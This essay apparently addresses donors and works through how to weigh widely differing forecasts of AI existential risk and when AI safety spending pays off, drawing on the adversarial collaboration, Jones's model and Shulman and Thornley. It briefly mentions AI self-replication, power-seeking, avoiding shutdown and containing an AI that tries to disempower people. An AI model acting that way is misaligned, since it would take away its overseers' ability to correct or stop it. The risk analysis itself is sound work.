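Informed people who answer the same question at the same time can differ more than a hundredfold about the risk from AI. In spring 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in one group and 0.12% in another. A funder has to choose between such figures or combine them long before anyone learns who was right.

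### Eight weeks of argument

Both figures come from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up because the two sides in its 2022 tournament had barely persuaded each other, and some readers blamed a lack of serious discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of this second group.

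Over eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs by video every fortnight to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Persuasion doesn't explain much of even that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

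Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the stalemate, because each side could state the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

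The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's 20% is more striking under this definition, and neither group's figure covers most kinds of permanent disempowerment, such as a future in which AI rules over billions of people. The sceptics' doubts about AI killing every last person explain only part of the gap. The sceptics gave a 1% probability to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the concerned group gave 32%.

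The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 33. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

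Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The two sides also expected different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group gave the most weight to progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and to real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. They made these forecasts three years before the security incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some of their views.

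### Two averages, six times apart

If discussion won't produce agreement, a decision-maker can average the estimates. The arithmetic mean is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the concerned group and about 0.0012 for the sceptics. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

and converting back to a probability gives 0.0173/1.0173, or 1.7%.

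People who favour the geometric mean object that the arithmetic mean hardly changes when a low estimate becomes far lower. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. Commenters on the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* also report that the geometric mean has been more accurate than the arithmetic mean on Metaculus questions. One of them ran a simulation that helps explain why. Each simulated forecaster watches the same evidence come in but stops at a different, unknown time. Those who watch longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts, so a good average should lean towards the extremes, as the geometric mean does.

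The AI dispute probably doesn't work like this. The sceptics didn't reach 0.12% by following the evidence for longer than the concerned group. An extreme probability can reflect a low starting point, as the same post shows with 20 coin tosses, where any particular sequence of heads and tails has about a one-in-a-million chance. If one expert gives that figure for a sequence and another gives 10%, the second expert is the one claiming to know something unusual about the coin.

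The post defends the arithmetic mean when one of several models is roughly right and you don't know which. If the concerned group and the sceptics are equally likely to have the right model, the laws of probability require an overall probability of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or about 10%. The geometric mean can break those laws. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds puts each event at about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The answers can be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the probability of an event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

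The arithmetic mean is the right choice for calculating expected value. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the existing risk. That is 2 percentage points if the concerned group is right and 0.012 points if the sceptics are right. If each group is equally likely to be right, the expected reduction is about 1 point, equivalent to saving 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. The geometric mean would give 0.17 points and 14 million people, understating the benefit sixfold.

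The even chances are an assumption, though. The institute chose 11 people from each side because they disagreed, so the equal numbers say nothing about which side is more likely to be right. Changing the weights changes the answer a great deal:

| Chance that the concerned group is right | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% |

Someone who uses the geometric mean, 1.7%, in an expected-value calculation is acting as if the concerned group had about an 8% chance of being right. That could be reasonable, but it needs an argument about the two groups, which the formula doesn't provide.

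The table also shows how much the highest estimate influences the arithmetic mean. A commenter on the same post imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in 10. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Averaging is a mistake here because it gives the tenth person a 10% chance of being right, when everybody knows how lotteries work. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, but the example is a good reason not to give weight to a forecast merely because somebody has made it.

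### Bates's 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to the Future Fund's contest, Alex Bates applied the geometric mean to a whole chain of premises. Bates argued that the usual way of multiplying the premises' probabilities hides how uncertain each one is. Bates adapted Carlsmith's argument into six steps from the invention of AGI to catastrophe and collected probabilities for them from 42 people, mostly readers of forums that often discuss AI risk. A computer picked one person's answer to each step at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

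More than half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean (again using odds) was about 1.6%. Low results are common because one low answer can reduce a product by a larger factor than one high answer can increase it. For example, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

All this correctly describes the 5,000 results, but the 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe. One reader objected with a betting example. In a simplified version, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 1% of the time and one that lands heads 49% of the time. You draw a coin at random and toss it once, so the chance of heads is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If someone offers you $80 for heads and takes $20 for tails, you gain $5 on average, but you would turn the bet down if you used the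 9%.

Bates's own results have the same problem. In about 5% of the runs, the risk was at least 50%. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5% to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the runs was about 9.7%, almost exactly the product of the average answers to each step, calculated without any sampling. The headline figure is therefore low because of the choice of average.

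Another problem with drawing each answer from a different person is that it lowers the average, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps 30% and another gives each step 90%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 0.07% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 4.7%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17%, although gaps in the survey data may account for some of the increase.

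Bates argued more convincingly that a funder should look at the spread as well as the average. If the world is probably fairly safe but might be very dangerous, it is worth a lot of money to find out which is true, and the two cases call for different precautions. Bates thought it would be most informative to study whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower them. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that such research would help quickly, since even its best crux was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

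### Forecasters or experts?

The weights should depend on which group is more likely to be right. Superforecasters' accuracy is better documented, but most of the evidence comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. There is some evidence that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on certain subjects, though they are much less accurate than over two years. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts to 2100 will be.

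Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. A forecaster who rates events at 0.12% would need about 300 of them in a row not to happen to show that the true rate is below 1%. On AI, superforecasters have not done better than experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This favours the experts only slightly, because the two camps in the collaboration already agreed that very capable AI was likely this century.

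The experts know more about how AI systems work and have spent longer on the arguments, but no one has a record of predicting when a technology will escape human control. The project also selected the concerned group for its high estimates and the sceptics for their low ones, so neither group's median shows what AI researchers or good forecasters as a whole believe.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more justification than expecting the past to continue. A second commenter thought this was probably right but didn't help the group's case, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second commenter also took the group's failure to convince intelligent people with good track records as strong evidence against its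 argument. The same commenter added that the concerned participants had more reason to be biased, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

The sceptics' reaction deserves some weight, but it would deserve more if they had found a specific error in the argument. They mostly expressed distrust of arguments of that kind, which is a sensible starting point but a weak basis for 99.88% confidence. Someone who gives the sceptics' estimate three times as much weight as the concerned group's still arrives at a risk of about 5%.

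### Should anyone use these numbers?

All of this assumes that the estimates are informative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on them because they are "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI.

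They also argue that a track record can't show whether such estimates are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. A person could therefore overstate rare dangers ten-thousandfold for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell. The pseudonymous critic titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only for today's technology, which is not what people are worried about.

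Molly Hickman, who worked on the adversarial collaboration and later joined Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who reject the numbers still judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would make catastrophe more likely, which raises the question of how much more likely. They also favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and Hickman asks what range. A word such as "negligible" hides the disagreement, because it may mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another.

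Hickman's best evidence that such forecasts can be useful is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Users put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But the question covered the next year, and troops were already at the border, so it does little to show that anyone can forecast extinction.

More importantly, a donor who refuses to give a number still has to choose. If funding AI safety would do more good than buying malaria nets whenever the risk is above 2%, a donor who buys the nets is acting as if the risk were below 2%, and leaving that figure unstated only makes it harder to criticise.

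Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They object to governments using forecasts to justify restrictions, such as a ban on the open release of AI models, because a government owes the people affected a justification they can examine. Their objection is a good reason for governments to require more than a survey median before restricting anyone, but it isn't a reason for a donor dividing a budget to treat the risk as zero.

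### Carrying three figures forward

A practical approach is to do every later calculation with a low, a middle and a high figure. For AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, reasonable choices are 0.1%, 5% and 20%. The low and high figures are close to the two groups' medians. The middle figure is the weighted average for someone who gives the concerned group a one-in-four chance of being right. Readers who prefer other weights can replace it using the table above.

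If a grant is worth making even at 0.1%, or not worth making even at 20%, the donor doesn't need to settle the probability. If the answer changes between them, the donor should use the middle figure to decide and state the weights behind it. Where the benefit isn't proportional to the risk, the donor should calculate the benefit at 0.1% and at 20% and take the weighted average of the two.

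## Calculating the break-even probability when only living people count

Suppose a donor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Whether that is high enough to justify a grant depends on how much of the risk the grant would remove and on what the same money would do elsewhere. The break-even probability combines these into one number. It takes four inputs, none of which involves future generations:

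- *C*, the cost of the programme.
- *f*, the share of the risk that the programme removes.
- *N*, the number of people the catastrophe would kill.
- *k*, what the alternative pays for each life it saves.

If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the programme saves *p* × *f* × *N* lives on average. The same money would save *C*/*k* lives if it went to the alternative. The two are equal when

*p** = *C* / (*f* × *N* × *k*),

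and the programme is the better buy at any probability above *p**.

For illustration only, suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work would remove 0.1% of the risk to 8 billion people. That is a relative reduction, so it would cut a 10% risk to 9.99%. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, the break-even probability is

$1 billion / (0.001 × 8 billion × $5,000) = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The $5,000 figure is close to current prices. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, was last updated in September 2025 and lists four programmes that save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). The break-even probability is 3.6% at $3,500 and 2.3% at $5,500.

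*N* should include only people who would die, so if half of the donor's 5% is for permanent disempowerment that leaves most people alive, the relevant probability is 2.5%, which is exactly break-even. The break-even probability is higher for a donor who counts years of life rather than lives. A small child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, while an AI catastrophe 20 years from now might shorten the lives of people alive today by an average of 25 years. That donor would need a probability of 2.5% × 60/25, or 6%.

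### Why a government gets a different answer

Now suppose a US agency is considering the same $1 billion programme. It counts only 340 million Americans, but it values each life at $10 million. Its break-even probability is

$1 billion / (0.001 × 340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The agency and the donor agree about AI and the programme, but the agency's threshold is 85 times lower because it will pay 2,000 times as much to save each life, even though it counts only about a twenty-fourth as many people. At the low estimate of 0.1%, the agency should fund the programme and the donor should buy malaria nets.

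The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to face an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed, then 10,000 of them collect $10 million, and on average one dies. The figure therefore reflects what Americans will pay for their own safety, while GiveWell's figure is the cost of saving a child in some of the world's poorest places. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) used this difference to criticise the case for government spending, since the same money would save far more lives through global health programmes.

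That criticism holds for a donor, who can choose between the two, but it applies less to an agency whose job is to protect Americans. Even so, the agency may have cheaper ways to protect them. If it has an unfunded road safety scheme that would save lives for $1 million each, *k* is $1 million and the break-even probability rises to 0.3%. Passing the $10 million test therefore shows that a programme is worth doing, but not that it should come first.

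### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to work out how much a whole country should spend is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones begins by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending reduces the risk.

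The model adds the question of whether it works. One person, standing for the whole population, divides income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, humanity either dies out or carries on. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar would do as much good spent on consumption as on safety, which gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

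where *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety. Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first puts in figures he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

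The full version replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve along which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. At baseline, the risk is 1%, no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

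| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the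 United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't rely much on the comparison and says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

### The probability at which spending starts to pay

Zero is the best answer in the model when even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Spending starts to pay when

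*a* × *m* × risk × *v* > 1.

Here *a* measures how fast spending works, *m* is the removable share of the risk, and *v* is the value of a life in years of consumption. At baseline *a* is −10 × ln(0.5), or about 6.93, and *m* is 0.5. Jones reduces *v* from 180 to about 122, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because the model discounts the future by 1% a year. The threshold is therefore

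1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) ≈ 0.24%.

The paper also gives a rougher version of the condition, with 5 in place of 6.93 and 120 in place of 122, which puts the threshold at 0.33%. Under either version, a ten-year risk of 0.1% would justify no spending. The baseline risk of 1% would also justify none if spending were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, or if the removable share of the risk were one-fifth as large.

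The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament were well below this 0.24% threshold. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, or about 0.015% per decade between those dates, which is a sixteenth of the threshold. The domain experts' medians were 0.02% and 1.1%, or about 0.54% per decade, which is more than twice the threshold. Under this model, whether the United States should spend anything therefore depends on which group is right.

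### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The thresholds above are probably ten times too low. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarized the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A year of US GDP is about $31 trillion, and 0.25% of the US population of 340 million is 850,000 people, so each life saved would cost about $36 million. That is well above the model's value of $10 million per life, so spending on those terms should be a clear mistake, yet the model's optimal spending is large.

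The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. A period in the model lasts ten years, so spending 15.8% of its income means spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. But the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption and compares it with ten years' income as if that were one year's. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 6% of GDP a year, so even a programme that worked perfectly could not justify spending 15.8%.

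Counting the cost for all ten years raises the threshold from 0.24% to about 2.4%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best level of spending is then zero, and it would also be zero in far more than a third of the random runs. The domain experts' estimate of 0.54% per decade now falls below the threshold. The rest of the model still holds, but each result for a ten-year period applies at a risk ten times higher. For example, spending 8.3% of GDP is best if the ten-year risk is 5%, rather than 0.5%.

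This correction weakens the case for spending at least some money less than it might appear to, because Jones's curve is very pessimistic about small sums. It implies that the first $1 billion would remove only about 0.001% of the risk, roughly a ninetieth of the 0.1% in the illustration above. (Using Jones's figure in the simple formula for the US agency gives a break-even probability of 2.6%, close to the corrected threshold.) In a field that has received little money, the first billion should reduce the risk much more than the thousandth, since it can pay for the best projects, but a curve calibrated to a whole year's GDP can't show how much more.

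*The Economics of p(doom)* presents a second economic model that also supports heavy spending on safety even when the chance of catastrophe is low. This holds whether or not there is a limit to how much extra wealth can add to people's welfare, though that assumption does affect whether the riches AI might bring could justify the risk of building it. But the result concerns how much people should be willing to pay to eliminate the risk, and it doesn't show how much risk a given sum would remove.

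### The ordinary case for government action

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher bar than the 10% of humanity used in forecasting studies. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

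They then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system for spotting new pathogens in waste water, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points, which saves about 181,500 of 330 million people.
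2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs throughout. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, five times the cautious figure. With that estimate, the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

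The margin is thinner on some other standard measures. Health economists often value a year of healthy life directly, and at $100,000 a year the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. More importantly for AI, Shulman and Thornley allot only up to $10 billion of the money to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics.

AI risk alone could justify the spending, however. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion would break even by cutting it by about 0.0015 points. Ord's estimate of 10% per century for AI is about 1% per decade, so the work would need to remove only about 0.15% of the risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.015% per decade, it would need to remove almost 6%, even after accounting for extinction killing everyone rather than five people in nine.

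Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think a common longtermist argument would require too much of governments. According to that argument, losing all future generations would be such an overwhelming moral disaster that almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that accepted this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, seal trained colonists underground so that they could rebuild civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, and voters would soon remove it. Under cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. US agencies have had to use this method for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

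Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The most effective measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and measures that guard against the same danger make one another less useful. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once a government has adopted one, the other removes only a quarter of a point. The logic is sound, but "almost as much" is a judgement. They support it with a diagram that places each measure only provisionally, and they have no data on how quickly the returns to AI safety spending diminish.

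### What removing 1% of the risk would be worth

Hadshar's *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* calculates how much a government should pay for a 1% relative reduction in these risks, rather than whether a particular programme is worth its cost. It uses the superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament (XPT), a value of $7 million per life and a discount rate of 3%. Hadshar posted it as an unpolished draft with unchecked workings.

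For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 39 million expected deaths worldwide, of which 1.5 million are American. Removing 1% of the risk saves 15,000 American lives, worth $105 billion. Discounting over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 cuts this to about a tenth, or $10.5 billion. The other values for AI come from the same steps:

| Value of removing 1% of the AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
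|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, American lives only | $0.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Extinction, American lives only | $0.02 billion | $3.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Global catastrophe, all lives at the US value | $4.7 billion | $216.9 billion | $153.9 billion |
| Extinction, all lives at the US value | $0.5 billion | $89.1 billion | $274.5 billion |

The values for a global catastrophe are low because Hadshar assumes it would kill exactly 10% of people, the minimum that counts as one. They are also lower for 2100 than for 2050, although the risk by 2100 is higher, because Hadshar places every death at the end of the period and discounts it over the whole period. The columns therefore can't be added together.

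If the US government accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which sceptics like to quote, it should still pay up to $10.5 billion to remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction by 2100. If it accepted the AI experts' estimate of 3%, it should pay about $83 billion.

A donor who could buy malaria nets instead should offer much less. Replacing $7 million with $5,000 divides every value by 1,400, so the $274.5 billion for all lives by 2100 becomes about $200 million. Without discounting, it would be about $2 billion, ten times as much. Discounting makes sense for money because money can earn interest, but many philosophers deny that a death matters less because it happens later.

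### How much risk does money remove?

Every calculation so far depends on *f*, which nobody has measured. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 but written some years earlier, explains why. Medical researchers can give a drug to half their patients and compare the two groups, but no one can compare history with and without a research programme. Researchers could study intermediate results, for instance by comparing people who narrowly won a place on a training fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. Few organisations have tried this, and such a study would still not show whether the successful applicants made a catastrophe less likely.

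Most published figures give the price of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that reduction saves 800,000 lives on average, so a donor who can save a life for $5,000 elsewhere should pay up to $4 billion for it. The same post warns against confusing this value with what the reduction costs. Some published figures, including $3.5 billion and at least $70 billion for 0.01 points, are estimates of what the reduction is worth and provide no evidence about *f*.

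The most quoted figure is $100 million for 0.01 points. It comes from a forum user called Linch, who gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion in answer to a question in 2021. Linch worked backwards from one project that funders had recently come to favour, which he declined to identify, and adjusted for how much money might be available. In 2022 Linch called the figures off the cuff and thought the true price was more likely to be higher than lower. Another user arrived at $34 million to $340 million by assuming that grants for reducing existential risk were 10 to 100 times as good as grants for global health, but said this was the wrong method. Using either estimate to show that AI safety is a better use of money than malaria nets would be circular or close to it.

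The *Thresholds* post makes its own estimate for technical research on AI safety. It assumes that the whole field has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divides the field's cost by that reduction. With 300 to 10,000 people working for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, each 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. The payroll could be checked, but the risk reduction is a guess. The author explained that it was surely above 0.01% and surely below 5%, and that 2% seemed a reasonable maximum. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected it could be higher.

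The post also quotes default settings from a calculator by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. If that means 0.6 percentage points, each reduction of 0.01 points costs $133 million to $333 million. The post gives $1.6 million to $4 million, which looks like a division error. Rethink Priorities offered the settings to illustrate how to compare causes.

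Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but gives no further reason to believe it.

The table puts the estimates on one scale:

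| Estimate | Price of 0.01 points | Cost per life saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linch, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 | Impression of available grants |
| AI safety research, in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,560 | Guess at what the field has achieved |
| Rethink Priorities' defaults | $133 million to $333 million | $170 to $420 | Illustration |
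| Shulman and Thornley | $8 billion to $40 billion | $16,000 to $80,000 | Thought experiment |
| Jones | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 million | Assumption |

(The cost per life counts people everywhere, and for Shulman and Thornley it assumes 5 billion deaths.)

The highest price is almost 700,000 times the lowest. Part of the difference is reasonable, since Jones is pricing a programme that would consume a country's entire output, Shulman and Thornley a programme that deals mostly with pandemics, and the others a few more researchers. But a donor can't tell how much of it comes from scale and how much from guesswork. The table also shows how a programme can be excellent value by a government's standards and poor value by a donor's. Shulman and Thornley's measures easily pass a US cost-benefit test. Yet on their best guess, if the measures cost the full $400 billion and the catastrophe would kill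 5 billion people worldwide, each life saved costs about three times as much as with malaria nets. (This leaves out the smaller disasters they would prevent.)

### Combining the price with the probability

The price of reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points depends on an estimate of the total risk. Someone who puts the total risk at one in six and thinks $1 billion reduces it by 0.1 points is claiming that $1 billion removes 0.6% of the risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't use that price, because $1 billion would then eliminate the risk entirely, but could use the 0.6%. At Linch's two prices, $1 billion removes 0.6% or 0.06% of the risk, and the donor's break-even probability is about 0.4% or 4%. Both break-even probabilities are below the middle estimate of 5% and above the low estimate of 0.1%.

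Other writers estimate the share directly. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes another 5% of the risk. The only source is a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and Hazem says that nobody has measured it. Under Hazem's assumption, if the research so far has cost $5 billion, another $1 billion is about a quarter of a doubling and would remove 1.3% of the risk, which puts the donor's break-even point at about 0.2%.

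Since the probability and the share are both in dispute, it can be easier to fix the first and ask how large the second must be. To justify spending $1 billion, the money would have to remove at least this much of the risk:

| Probability of catastrophe | Donor who could save lives for $5,000 | US agency that pays $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.0006% |
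| 20% | 0.0125% | 0.00015% |

A donor who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% has to believe that $1 billion would remove one part in 2,000 of the risk. That is a modest reduction, and all three published guesses about small budgets are at least that large over most or all of their range. A donor who puts the probability at 0.1% has to believe the money would remove one part in 40, which is a lot to expect from a few thousand more researcher-years. One commenter on Hadshar's post said they had never seen a published calculation of this kind for a real grant to reduce existential risk.

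All of this assumes that the money would do some good, which several people in the field doubt. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the same post that the hard part is making the effect positive at all, since even worthless research draws attention away from better work. The *Thresholds* post adds that people who were worried about AI helped found some of the companies now racing to build it. A commenter on Jones's paper feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing.

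The formula can account for the possibility that a grant does harm by using the grant's average effect. According to another comment on Hazem's post, Rethink Priorities' default for a small AI project is a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. Suppose the $1 billion programme has a 70% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk and a 30% chance of adding 0.1%. On average it removes 0.04%, which raises the donor's break-even probability from 2.5% to 6.25%, above the middle estimate. No probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify the grant if harm were as likely as help, and a higher probability would make the grant worse if harm were more likely.

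## Adding the value of future generations

In the last section's example, the chance of catastrophe had to be at least 2.5% for $1 billion of AI safety work to save as many lives as the same money spent on malaria nets. That example counted only the 8 billion people now alive. If it also matters that a catastrophe would prevent good lives in the future, the required chance is lower.

Let *M* be everything a catastrophe would destroy, measured in multiples of the present generation. If only living people count, *M* is 1. The break-even formula becomes

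*p** = *C* / (*f* × *M* × *N* × *k*),

which for this donor is 2.5% divided by *M*:

| *M* | Donor's break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 0.0025% |
| 12,500 | 0.0002% |

If *M* is 25, the threshold falls to 0.1%, the low estimate of the risk from AI. So a donor who accepts the sceptics' probability should still fund the programme if more than 25 generations' worth of value is at stake.

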